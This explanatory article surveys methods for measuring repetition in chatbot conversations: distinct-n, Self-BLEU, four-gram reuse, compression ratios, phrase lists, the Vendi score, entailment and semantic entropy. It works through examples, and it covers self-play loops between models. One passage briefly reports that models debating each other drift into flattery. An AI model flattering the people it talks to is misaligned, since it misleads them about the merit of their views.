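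Huang and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-5.2. A model judge had flagged 96 replies for wrongly carrying over instructions, code or false facts from earlier replies. All 96 errors disappeared when the researchers replaced the earlier replies with filler, though some might have disappeared on a second attempt even without the filler. The test also left out carried-over style, the category closest to repetition, which had only six cases.

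### When two models talk to each other

The benchmark Role-Play Bench and most tests with simulated users use self-play, in which models play both the user and the chatbot. One drawback is that either model can start a loop.

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (December 2025) had Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B take turns writing 25 passages each, starting from one of 50 opening sentences. It compared consecutive passages by shared words, shared phrases, embeddings and a measure of coherence. By manual inspection, 35 of the 50 conversations fell into a repetitive loop. In one, a reflection on train stations at night became a list of sentences beginning "I like to go to the local", followed by a place such as a grocery store, pharmacy or post office.

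With 50 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for that 70% rate is about 56% to 81%. The rate would probably be lower for chatbots, because both models tested were base models with no instructions to converse. A 50-token limit also often cut them off mid-sentence, and each model received only the other's latest passage, so neither had the earlier text it needed to detect repetition.

Models trained for chat also loop, in more elaborate ways. Their conversations can fall into an attractor state, a pattern that a conversation settles into from many different starting points. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes pairs of models that spent 30 to 50% of their turns saying goodbye, and one pair that alternated between "Until then" and "The echo endures" for about the last 12 turns. Other pairs turned a big question into a governance framework and refined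 its procedures indefinitely.

For *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (June 2026), Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. The models came from several companies and included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.1. Some debates paired two copies of one model, and others paired different models. The researchers compared embeddings of the replies after subtracting the average for each topic, and had a model judge score traits such as flattery and agreement.

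When a model debated itself, its final replies tended to end up in a region of the embedding space characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Neutral roles gave a similar pattern, as did repeat runs with three random seeds. One of the statistics offered for this is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread W_A of the first model's replies around their mean, and Ko and Geiping treat values above 1 as a sign of separation. But for spreads W_A and W_B and means μ_A and μ_B, the ratio equals

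1 + (W_B + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²) / W_A

which cannot fall below 1 even if the two models' replies are completely mixed together. The plots and repeat runs are better evidence.

When different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself. Some of that would happen in any shared conversation, because both sides are discussing the same points. GPT-4.1 nano moved further towards its partners than Claude Haiku did, averaging 0.665 against 0.266 on a scale where 0 means that a model ended where it does on its own and 1 means that it moved all the way to its partner's usual position. Claude Haiku's partners began to comment more on the conversation itself, and GPT-4o mini's partners became more flattering.

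This matters for simulated users because a test may treat a habit as the chatbot's own when the chatbot picked it up from the model playing the user. A model can also settle into a characteristic style without repeating itself, and Ko and Geiping's final-turn comparisons do not measure how similar one model's successive replies are.

Neither experiment can show how often repetition occurs in conversations with people. A person gets bored, changes the subject, brings news from outside the conversation or closes the app, and any of these can break a loop. Models may also behave differently with each other. A commenter on the forum post noticed that copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to detect immediately that they were talking to another AI. The experiments do show that a loop can involve both speakers, so an evaluator should measure repetition in the simulated user's messages as well. The evaluator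 should also look closely at the turns just before a loop, since Kim and colleagues found in a speech chatbot that the word that came to dominate had already been growing more frequent.

### A usable design

A reasonable test of one chatbot would run 50 scenarios three times each, with 20 chatbot replies per conversation, for a total of 150 conversations and 3,000 replies. The chatbot should see all its earlier replies in the conversation. The simulated user should run on a different company's model, and rerunning some scenarios with a second simulator would show how much the result depends on the simulator. Another 20 conversations with paid testers, at perhaps $600, would roughly check the results against real people.

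More scenarios usually improve precision more than additional runs do. If the repetition score varies between scenarios with standard deviation σ_s and between runs of one scenario with σ_r, the variance of the average over n scenarios and k runs is

(σ_s² + σ_r² / k) / n

With σ_s = 0.12 and σ_r = 0.09, 50 scenarios run three times give a 95% margin of about ±0.036, while 150 scenarios run once give ±0.024. Repeat runs are still useful because they show whether a loop recurs in the same scenario or happened once by chance.

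Early and late turns need separate results because an average over all turns hides how repetition changes during a conversation. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) counted how often replies restated earlier content. When the user gave no new information about their intent, redundancy rose from 44.2% at turn 4 to 59.2% at turn 12. When the user clarified their intent, redundancy started lower, at 36.2%, but ended higher, at 77.4%.

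The measure itself may cause part of any such rise. Herbster and colleagues note that a score for text repeated from any earlier reply tends to rise as the conversation gets longer, because there is more text to match, so they report an unadjusted model alongside each adjusted one. Another solution is to compare replies only within windows of equal size. For example, replies 1 to 5 and replies 16 to 20 each form ten pairs.

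To calculate error bars, the evaluator should resample whole conversations, because turns from the same conversation are not independent. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that users' behaviour clusters by conversation. Users checked or challenged the chatbot in 28.7% of exchanges overall, but in at least 70.6% of exchanges in the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations. A chatbot's repetition probably clusters too, since a conversation that has begun to loop tends to keep looping.

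If ρ is the correlation between scores of turns in the same conversation and m is the number of turns, treating turns as independent understates the variance by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 turns and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 6.7. The 3,000 replies then carry about as much information as 450 independent ones, and error bars that treat each turn as independent would be too narrow by a factor of 2.6.

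The bootstrap avoids having to estimate ρ. The evaluator draws a random sample of conversations with replacement, the same size as the original set, keeping every turn of each conversation. They recalculate the score on that sample and repeat the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. Li and colleagues used 10,000 such samples in an experiment where they edited one reply at a time. When each scenario has three runs, the evaluator should draw scenarios instead of conversations, to keep the runs together. To compare two chatbots, each sample should use the same scenarios for both. Otherwise, a scenario that tends to make any chatbot repeat itself could count against only one of them.

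## Counting repeated words and sentence patterns

Counting words is the easiest way to look for repetition in a set of conversations, because it needs no raters or model judges. The same text also always gets the same score. Most of the counts use n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. The examples below apply these counts to transcripts A and B, ignoring case and punctuation. Unless stated otherwise, no n-gram spans two replies.

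### Distinct-n

The oldest of these measures in chatbot research is distinct-n:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The three replies in A contain 28 bigrams, of which 16 are different, so distinct-2 is 0.57. Six bigrams, from "that sounds" to "you tried", occur in every reply. B also has 28 bigrams, all different, and scores 1.0.

Published values are not always comparable because some researchers divide by the number of words instead. Li, Galley and colleagues did this, as did Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) in *Antislop*, a study of phrases that models overuse. With that formula, A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.90, even though B never repeats a bigram.

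The evaluator must also pool the replies before counting, because scoring each reply separately and averaging gives A, the repetitive transcript, a better score than B. No word occurs twice within any one reply in A, so its average distinct-1 is 1.0. B averages 0.97 because its first reply uses "a" twice.

Some published comparisons of models and people measure only this variety within a text. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared 120 model texts with 240 human texts using the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), which is distinct-1 averaged over sliding windows of a fixed length. The model texts averaged 43.0 and the human texts 38.5, so the model texts had a more varied vocabulary on average. The 120 model texts could still have been very similar to one another.

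Larger values of n make the measure less sensitive to ordinary grammar. Any long text repeats "the" and "of the", but people seldom repeat the same four-word sequence. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports a four-gram ratio of 0.989 for *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American historian's autobiography. Conversation is looser than literary prose, so a chatbot should not have to match that figure.

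### Overlap between replies

Distinct-n gives one number for the whole set and does not identify which replies are alike. Self-BLEU compares them in pairs. It uses BLEU, a score that researchers designed for comparing a machine translation with a reference translation. If pₙ is the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in the reference, then

BLEU = b × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

where b is a penalty that lowers the score of a text shorter than its reference. Self-BLEU treats each reply in turn as the reference for the others and averages the results. When the first reply in A is the reference for the second, the four shares are 7/11, 6/10, 5/9 and 4/8, and BLEU is 0.57. The average over all pairs, in both directions, is 0.60. For B it is 0.

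Because BLEU multiplies the four shares, two replies with no four-word phrase in common score 0 even if several three-word phrases match, unless the software smooths the zeros. The average can also hide a few near-identical replies among many different ones. Large sets take a long time to score, since 3,000 replies form about 4.5 million pairs. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimated that pairwise scores for about 50,000 short texts would take between 48 and 800 hours. A conversation of 20 replies has only 190 pairs and takes very little time.

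Self-BLEU ignores the order of the replies, but a user reads them in order. Herbster and colleagues used a measure that respects it. If G_t is the set of different four-grams in reply t, the share that the chatbot has already used is

R_t = |G_t ∩ (G₁ ∪ … ∪ G_{t−1})| / |G_t|

In A, the second reply reuses 4 of its 8 four-grams and the third reuses 4 of its 7, so R₂ is 0.50 and R₃ is 0.57. B reuses none. This is probably the most useful word-based measure of repetition across turns, because it scores each reply and lets the evaluator list the reused phrases. Some reuse, such as repeating the full name of a medicine, is unavoidable. Excluding four-grams that the user wrote first removes much of this reuse.

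A measure that counts shared four-grams can miss repetition when one word changes. "That sounds really hard" and "That sounds incredibly hard" have no four-gram in common. ROUGE-L catches the overlap because it uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and here that sequence is three of the four words. In Ko and Geiping's debates between models, ROUGE-L between a model's consecutive turns rose as the conversation went on, so the model was reusing more of its wording. The similarity of the turns' embeddings, which reflects similarity in meaning, stayed flat or fell.

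| Measure | Transcript A | Transcript B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2, replies pooled | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Distinct-1, averaged over single replies | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.60 | 0 |
| Four-grams already used, second reply | 0.50 | 0 |
| Four-grams already used, third reply | 0.57 | 0 |

B repeats its moves but passes all of these tests except the misleading average. Zhan and colleagues had the same difficulty with real emotional-support conversations. Word overlap between consecutive replies was higher for the models than for the human supporters, but it did not measure how often the models repeated a conversational move.

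### Finding when a conversation breaks down

Separate scores for early and late turns can show that repetition grew, but not when the chatbot got stuck. In their study of speech chatbots, Kim and colleagues measured when repetition began. They calculated

Seq-Rep-4 = 1 − (number of different four-grams / total number of four-grams)

over windows of 32 words, each starting 16 words after the previous one. A window counted as repetitive if it scored at least 0.30. The onset of repetition was the start of the first of two consecutive repetitive windows, so that one repeated phrase would not count as a breakdown.

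The researchers chose the 0.30 threshold by looking at examples. A full window has 29 four-grams, so reaching the threshold takes nine duplicates. In a window that scored 0.10, the speaker said twice that a computer had "got to be a laptop", which is normal repetition in ordinary speech. In a window that scored 0.31, the chatbot said "you can just kind of get away" three times.

Each chatbot listened to 40 recorded conversations for up to an hour. In the runs that became repetitive, the repetition began after an average of 10.3 minutes for PersonaPlex and 19.6 minutes for Moshi. The standard deviations were 7.1 and 7.5 minutes, so it was hard to predict when repetition would begin in any one conversation.

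The number of flagged runs depends on the threshold. In the 20 longest recordings, the rule flagged 17 Moshi runs at a threshold of 0.20, 14 at 0.30 and 11 at 0.40. The text that Moshi produced alongside its speech also understated the problem. The rule flagged 26 of the 40 Moshi runs from that text, but all 40 when the researchers applied it to transcripts of the speech.

Some conversations end before any breakdown, and counting them as successes underestimates the risk. Kim and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies the shares of ongoing conversations that get past each point without breaking down. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations start looping at reply 8, another 30 end normally, and 12 of the remaining 60 start looping at reply 15. The estimated share still free of loops is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, whereas counting only the 22 loops gives 0.78. The method assumes that the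 conversations that ended early were no more likely to loop than the others, which is doubtful if bored users tend to leave.

This definition of onset needs adjusting for text chatbots. Transcript A, joined into one string of 31 words, has 28 four-grams, 8 of them duplicates, so it scores 0.29, just below the threshold. Real chatbots often write replies of 150 words or more, and a 32-word window would never contain the openings of two such replies. The measure would therefore detect a chatbot stuck on a phrase but miss one that starts every reply identically. For text, the evaluator could instead define onset as the first of two consecutive replies in which R_t passes some threshold, and set that threshold using conversations that people have marked as repetitive or not.

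### Compression and grammar

File compression gives another measure of repetition. The program gzip shortens a file by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is

CR = original size / compressed size

and a higher value means more repetition. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, one model, FlanT5, wrote news summaries that averaged 21 words, the same as the human-written summaries of those articles. The model's summaries had a ratio of 2.67 and the human ones 2.28.

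Compression is fast and detects repeats of any length, including repeated formatting. But gzip looks back only 32 kilobytes, or about 5,500 words of English. This covers a conversation of 20 replies with 200 words each, but in a pool of 3,000 such replies, gzip would compare each reply only with the 27 or so before it, so the order of the file would affect the score. Three short replies such as those in A are too little text to measure this way, because the fixed parts of a compressed file would make up much of its size.

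An evaluator can measure repeated grammar by replacing every word with its part-of-speech tag and compressing the result. The replies in A share their first seven words and their first eight tags, because the eighth words, "making", "going" and "practising", are all the same form of a verb. A syntactic template is a recurring sequence of tags.

Tags also reveal a similarity in B that word counts miss. "A weekly plan may help" and "An earlier bedtime could make" both follow the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, auxiliary, verb. Whether a program finds this match depends on its settings. The study's compression score uses a set of 36 tags that separates comparatives such as "earlier" from other adjectives, so only the last three tags match. The software released with the study can also list templates, but only those that occur in more than two texts, and this one occurs in only two of the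 texts in B.

Short sequences of part-of-speech tags recur in all English prose, so a template score is hard to interpret without a score for human text to compare it with. In the study, the human summaries of one set of articles had a part-of-speech compression ratio of 5.33, and GPT-4's had 5.46. These ratios are more than twice as high as those for words because there are far fewer distinct tags than distinct words, so the two kinds of ratio need separate limits.

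Model-written text can have more varied vocabulary than human text but less varied grammar. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) measured the Shannon entropy of both features in news text, where higher values mean more variety. For grammatical constructions, the human text scored 3.342 and the models scored between 3.221 and 3.284. For vocabulary, the human text scored 4.727, and every model except Falcon scored higher, up to 4.877. A test of vocabulary alone would have rated the text from most of these models, which are now old, as more varied than the journalists' text.

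### Phrases that models overuse

The measures so far compare a chatbot's replies with each other. A phrase list instead compares them with human writing. Paech and colleagues had each of several models write 2,000 pieces of fiction and calculated, for every word or phrase p,

ρ(p) = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

The human text came from a database of word frequencies, stories on Reddit and out-of-copyright books. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common in the output of Google's Gemma 3 12B as in the human text. The trigram "heart hammered ribs", counted after removing common words such as "against", was 1,192 times as common. Sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were up to 6.3 times as common in some models' output as in human writing.

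A very large ratio often means only that people hardly ever use the phrase. If people write a phrase once in ten million words and a chatbot writes it once in ten thousand, the ratio is 1,000, but a user would still rarely see it. An opening sentence repeated in every reply could have a far lower ratio and annoy that user much sooner. An evaluator should therefore report how often each phrase occurs as well as the ratio.

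The best-known score of this kind is the Slop-Score from EQ-Bench, a set of benchmarks for chatbots' writing and social skills. "Slop" is a popular term for formulaic AI text. According to *Output-Space Search* (2026), the score gives 60% of the weight to overused words, 25% to "not X, but Y" constructions and 15% to overused trigrams. That study used embeddings to place stories on a scale running towards one model's default style, and found that a story's position correlated with its Slop-Score at 0.56. The score therefore partly reflects a model's default style, but much of the variation comes from something else.

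*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, notes that EQ-Bench built the score for creative writing and essays, and recommends validating it separately for conversation. A list drawn from fiction is unlikely to include "That sounds really hard". The score also doesn't depend on whether a phrase recurs within a conversation, so a chatbot loses points for writing "tapestry" once in 20 replies but not for opening all 20 with the same unlisted sentence.

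Phrase lists also go out of date. *SlopBench* (2026) counted 16 kinds of supposed AI phrasing, including "delve", em dashes and "do not hesitate", in emails, essays, chat and social media posts. Each kind scored 0 if a model used it no more than people did and 100 if it used it at least three times as often. For six of the 16, including three of the best-known, the median score across models was 0 in every domain where the benchmark scored them. *SlopBench* recommends removing items that never separate models from people. Training a model against a list can also give it new habits that the list doesn't cover.

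Lists also need rebuilding for each family of models. Paech and colleagues found that related models overuse similar phrases, but that these phrases differ between families. A list built from one company's chatbot would probably make a rival's look better than it is. Even an up-to-date list covers only part of what readers dislike. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) treats slop as too vague to measure directly, so it combines several characteristics that experts named.

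### Which scores to report

Many of these measures overlap, so reporting all of them would add little. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* tested which ones give separate information. It sampled 500 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM, and scored summaries written by six models, including GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral. It also scored the articles, their opening sentences and human-written summaries.

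The compression ratio had moderate to high correlations with most of the other word-based scores, so it can replace them. Its correlation with Self-BLEU was weak. The study also tested a pairwise score based on embeddings, which hardly differed between human and model text. It recommends reporting the average text length along with four scores: the compression ratio, the part-of-speech compression ratio, Self-BLEU and a self-repetition score. This choice of scores is less certain for chatbots, because the study used news summaries rather than conversations and had at most nine data points for each correlation, from six models and three kinds of human text.

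The self-repetition score needs particular care. For each text it is

log(N₁ + N₂ + … + N_k + 1)

where k is the number of four-grams in the text and Nᵢ is the number of other texts that contain the i-th one. By this formula every reply in A scores log 9 = 2.20 and every reply in B scores 0. The published scores, however, are close to what text length alone would give.

| Texts | Average words | Log of the average number of four-grams | Published self-repetition |
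|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries, XSUM | 21 | 2.89 | 2.91 |
| GPT-4 summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | 55 | 3.96 | 3.91 |
| StableLM summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | 133 | 4.87 | 4.94 |
| Full articles, CNN/Daily Mail | 452 | 6.11 | 6.22 |

This would happen if the software added 1 for every four-gram instead of once per text. B would then average 1.98 without repeating anything. Two models' summaries of the CNN/Daily Mail articles scored about 0.5 lower than their length predicts, possibly because their lengths varied widely. Most of the other sources scored close to the prediction. For conversations, R_t measures the same kind of reuse and is easier to interpret, so an evaluator could reasonably report it instead of self-repetition, alongside the other three scores.

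### Correcting for length

Length affects nearly all of these scores. Among the study's human-written texts, full CNN/Daily Mail articles had a compression ratio of 2.62, while the first three sentences of the same articles had a ratio of 2.37. When the researchers cut all the texts for each article to the length of the shortest, the two ratios were almost identical, at 2.27, which suggests that the original difference came from length rather than from more repetitive writing later in the articles.

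Distinct-n falls with length because a writer reuses common words and introduces new ones more and more slowly. Heaps' law, a common approximation, gives the number of different words in a text of N words as K × N^β, where K is a constant and β is below 1. Distinct-1 is then K × N^(β−1). If β is 0.7, a text ten times as long has half the distinct-1. A chatbot that writes long replies will therefore look more repetitive than one that writes short replies with the same habits.

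Some researchers adjust the formula to compensate for length. Root-TTR divides the number of different words by √N, which removes the effect of length only if β is 0.5. With β at 0.7, it would favour the longer text instead, by a factor of about 1.6. MTLD, used in *GenTREC* (2025), measures the average length of text over which distinct-1 stays above a fixed level. Paech and colleagues averaged six scores into a diversity measure they describe as length-controlled, but three of those scores, distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3, still depend on length.

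A simpler method is to use the same number of replies from each chatbot and the same number of words from each reply. Shortening the replies can change the ranking. Among the full-length CNN/Daily Mail summaries, StableLM's had the highest compression ratio, 2.72, compared with 2.54 for Llama-2's. After truncation, Llama-2's had the highest, 2.96, and StableLM's had 2.39. Llama-2 may have opened its summaries with stock phrases, which would make up a larger part of a shortened text.

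Truncation discards the ends of long replies, where a chatbot may keep asking the same closing question. Scoring the first and last 30 words of each reply separately would cover both openings and endings. If a chatbot with shorter replies is added, the evaluator may also have to cut every earlier sample again and recompute its score. A fixed window, as in MATTR or Seq-Rep-4, avoids this because its size does not depend on the shortest text.

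For R_t, the problem is the growing history that Herbster and colleagues noted. Suppose any four-gram in a reply has a 1% chance of appearing in a given earlier reply by coincidence. The expected share already used at reply t is

1 − 0.99^(t−1)

The share of a reply's four-grams (four-word sequences) that appeared in earlier replies rises as a conversation goes on, even if the chatbot's habits never change. If each earlier reply independently has a 1% chance of containing a given four-gram, the expected share is 1% at the second reply and 17% at the twentieth. Longer replies also raise the share, because each one adds more four-grams to the history. The evaluator can limit the effect by comparing each reply, from the fifth onward, only with the four before it. That keeps the number of earlier replies constant, but it would miss a phrase that returns every six turns.

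In a comparison run, the evaluator keeps the full history and also scores a second set of conversations, written by people or another chatbot, with the same number of turns and about the same number of words per turn. If the tested chatbot reuses 40% of its four-grams at reply 20 and the comparison reuses 17%, the 23-point difference is not due to the length of the history.

The comparison set should not be the same chatbot's replies from other conversations. If the chatbot opens every conversation with the same sentence, that sentence will appear in both sets, and subtracting one score from the other will cancel out the repetition the evaluator wants to measure.

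## Measuring repeated meaning

Measures that count repeated words can miss repetition when a chatbot rewords itself. "Losing a job hurts" and "It is painful to be let go" have no words in common, but a user who reads both learns nothing new from the second. To find this kind of repetition, an evaluator has to compare the replies' meanings. Most methods compare the replies' embeddings. Others classify the logical relation between two replies, or group replies that express the same idea. Researchers designed most of these methods to compare many replies to a single prompt, so they need some changes to work on successive turns of a conversation.

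### Average similarity

The most common measure is the mean pairwise cosine similarity. If uᵢ is the embedding of reply i, scaled to length 1, the cosine similarity of two replies is the product uᵢ · uⱼ. The average over all pairs of n replies is

c̄ = 2 / [n(n − 1)] × Σ uᵢ · uⱼ, summed over i < j

For large sets, the same number can be calculated without comparing every pair. It equals (n‖ū‖² − 1) / (n − 1), where ū is the average of all the embeddings.

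The average does not show how the similarity is distributed, which an evaluator would want to know. Suppose a chatbot gives ten replies, nine identical and one completely unrelated. Of the 45 pairs, 36 have a cosine of 1 and nine have a cosine of 0, so the average is 0.80. Ten mild rewordings of one another, each pair with a cosine of 0.80, have the same average.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a better summary from ecology. Ecologists describe a forest by its effective number of species, which is the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. The Vendi score does the same for any set of items whose similarity can be calculated. The evaluator puts the cosines in an n × n table, divides every entry by n and finds the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. These add up to 1 and describe how the set divides among independent directions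 of variation. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For two replies with cosine similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if the replies are unrelated (both eigenvalues are 0.5) and 1 if they are identical (the eigenvalues are 1 and 0). At s = 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38.

| Ten replies | Average cosine | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
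| All identical | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nine identical, one unrelated | 0.80 | 1.38 |
| Every pair at 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.38 |
| Two unrelated ideas, five copies each | 0.44 | 2.00 |
| All unrelated | 0.00 | 10.00 |

The Vendi score separates the two sets that have the same average. It also stays sensitive when there are many ideas. As the number of equally common, unrelated ideas doubles from 2 to 4 to 8, the score doubles each time, while the average dissimilarity (counting each reply's comparison with itself) rises only from 0.50 to 0.75 to 0.88.

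With real embeddings, however, the score doesn't equal the number of ideas, because replies to one prompt have fairly high cosines even when their ideas differ. Fifty replies with fifty different ideas would score only 5.8 if every pair had a cosine of 0.70, while fifty rewordings of one idea would score 2.7 if every pair had a cosine of 0.85. The score also depends on the number of replies. If every pair has a cosine of 0.80, ten replies score 2.4 and fifty score 3.5, so an evaluator should compare chatbots on equal numbers of replies.

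In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures, including these two. They built sets of 10,000 items that differed in only one respect: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. They checked whether each measure ranked the sets in the right order. Some sets contained simulated points, and others contained sentences from Wikipedia, with topics as the categories.

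On the Wikipedia sentences, the mean pairwise measure correlated with the correct order about half as strongly as it had on simulated data. The correlation averaged 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for graph entropy, which treats the texts as a network and measures how its connections are distributed. Su and colleagues advise against using the mean pairwise measure at all.

That advice depends partly on the embedding model. The mean pairwise measure detected uneven spread and a small number of categories poorly with one embedding model and reasonably well with another. With a third, trained to represent style, none of the measures could detect differences in topic, although that model might suit an evaluator looking for repeated style. The test also used single sentences in very large sets, whereas a conversation might have 20 replies of several paragraphs each. An evaluator who reports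 the mean pairwise measure for comparison with older studies should therefore report the Vendi score as well.

### Contradiction and entailment

Two opposite answers can have similar embeddings because they concern the same subject. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, instead used a model that labels each pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Stasaski and Hearst checked each pair in both directions, since "I sold my red car" entails "I sold my car" but not vice versa.

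The score adds 1 for each contradiction, subtracts 1 for each entailment and adds nothing for a neutral pair. In the paper's example, a speaker recalls hating hand-me-down clothes as a child, and three possible replies give six ordered comparisons. Two are contradictions, three are neutral and one is an entailment, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. Scores for sets of different sizes are comparable only after dividing each by n(n − 1), the number of ordered comparisons among n replies.

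The score was tested on two existing collections of replies to Reddit conversations. For one, crowd workers had written sets of five replies with either similar or different content, but always in varied wording. The score had a correlation of 0.59 with the instruction the workers were given, or 0.62 when weighted by the model's confidence. The correlation was 0.34 for distinct-n and 0.63 for people rating the sets. One embedding measure also reached 0.59, and the confidence intervals overlapped, so the test does not show that entailment is better than a good embedding.

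The other collection varied a model's temperature, which changes both wording and content. Distinct-n reached 0.89 on this collection, while the entailment score reached only 0.58. A measure of meaning therefore supplements word counts rather than replacing them.

Entailment was the most informative label. In the crowd workers' sets, the number of entailments correlated at −0.65 with people's diversity ratings, compared with 0.46 for contradictions and −0.08 for neutral pairs.

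### Entropy over meanings

Another approach sorts replies into groups with the same meaning and calculates how evenly the replies are spread across the groups. One such measure, *semantic entropy*, comes from research on whether a model is sure of its answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) sampled several answers to one question, grouped those that entailed each other, and calculated the entropy of the groups. The paper used high entropy as a sign that the model was unsure, but an evaluator measuring repetition would look for low entropy on questions that have many good answers.

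The original version weights each group by the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers, which many companies do not reveal. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a version that needs only counts. If nₖ of M replies fall in group k, the entropy is

H = −Σ (nₖ/M) log(nₖ/M)

and exp(H) is the effective number of ideas. If 40 of 50 replies express one idea and the other ten split equally between two more, exp(H) is 1.9. This equals the Vendi score when replies in the same group have a similarity of 1 and replies in different groups have a similarity of 0.

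The entropy depends on how the replies are grouped. Two-way entailment is a strict test, and *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example where it failed on two correct descriptions of heating ice because they presented the information in a different order. The problem is worse for long replies. Two 200-word pieces of advice will nearly always differ in some detail, so neither entails the other, and a repetitive chatbot could get the highest possible entropy. An evaluator can reduce the problem by summarising each reply's main idea in one sentence before grouping the replies.

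Grouping by embeddings tolerates small differences but needs a similarity cut-off. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared both approaches with a person's groupings. Agreement scores were all between 0.60 and 0.89, and neither approach was consistently better.

Han, Kim and Chang (2022), in *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation*, fixed the groups in advance. They divided the replies in a collection of everyday conversations into 20 clusters by embedding, assigned each of a chatbot's replies to the nearest cluster, and calculated the entropy of the replies' distribution across the clusters. Across eight combinations of model and sampling method, this score correlated at 0.81 with human judgements of diversity, against 0.35 for distinct-3. With only eight data points, however, the 95% interval around 0.81 runs from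 about 0.25 to 0.96.

Fixed clusters allow the replies to come from different conversations, which is an advantage. Han and colleagues point out that a chatbot might give the same varied set of replies to two completely different messages. A score calculated separately for each message would not detect this repetition. They also found that nearly half the replies in the original collection fell into five of the 20 clusters, so an even spread across the clusters is not a realistic target.

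### Answers that are different enough to be useful

Two stories can differ in wording and slightly in meaning and still be the same story with the names changed. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats two answers as functionally equivalent unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other.

They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this definition and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier. To score a model, they sample k answers to a prompt and compare each new answer with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that the classifier accepts, or starts a new one. The number of groups is distinct_k. A second score, utility_k, also counts quality:

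utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × uᵢ, summed over the answers that start a new group

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i, scored from 1 to 10 by a reward model, and p is the chance that the user asks for another answer, set at 0.8. Ten copies of an answer with quality 9 have a utility of 2.0, because only the first one counts, while ten different answers with quality 5 have a utility of 5.0.

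The benchmark has 100 prompts that the researchers wrote and 1,000 from real ChatGPT users. In ten samples at a temperature of 1, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 different answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. The very small Llama 3.2 1B had the highest count, 6.74, but its answers were poor enough that its utility was 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues report that larger models in a family are often less varied. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the count fell from 5.66 to 3.03 as model size increased. But Llama 3.1 405B was more varied than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-4o was more varied than GPT-4o mini.

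All 20 models are now old. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) ran the 100 written prompts on three Qwen3 models and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Of the 15 samples for each prompt, between 26% and 38% were functionally different, or about four to six answers. The largest Qwen3 model gave the most varied answers of the three. These counts can't be compared with the 2025 ones because Xu and Zhang used more samples, a lower temperature and a slightly different grouping rule. Newer figures for the leading commercial models are harder to find. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) lists NoveltyBench scores for several older Claude models but none for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

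The classifier's errors also affect the counts. On 100 pairs it had not seen, its accuracy was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. Suppose it wrongly matched one in five pairs of different answers, with independent errors. A new answer adds to the count only if the classifier distinguishes it from every existing group, so ten different answers would be counted as about 5.5 groups on average. This kind of error therefore lowers the count more for a highly varied model than for a repetitive one.

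The human comparison has a different weakness, in that it measures eight people against one model. Eight of the researchers each answered the 100 written prompts, and together their answers were more varied than those of most of the models. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its answers printed in the study. But the researchers note that any one person would probably name the same car every time.

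### How similar is too similar?

The best-known evidence that chatbots repeat themselves in meaning comes from the average similarity between replies. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 replies per prompt from each of 25 models, using 100 open-ended prompts from their Infinity-Chat collection. For 79% of the pairs of model and prompt, the average cosine similarity between replies exceeded 0.8. Replies from different models to the same prompt had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82.

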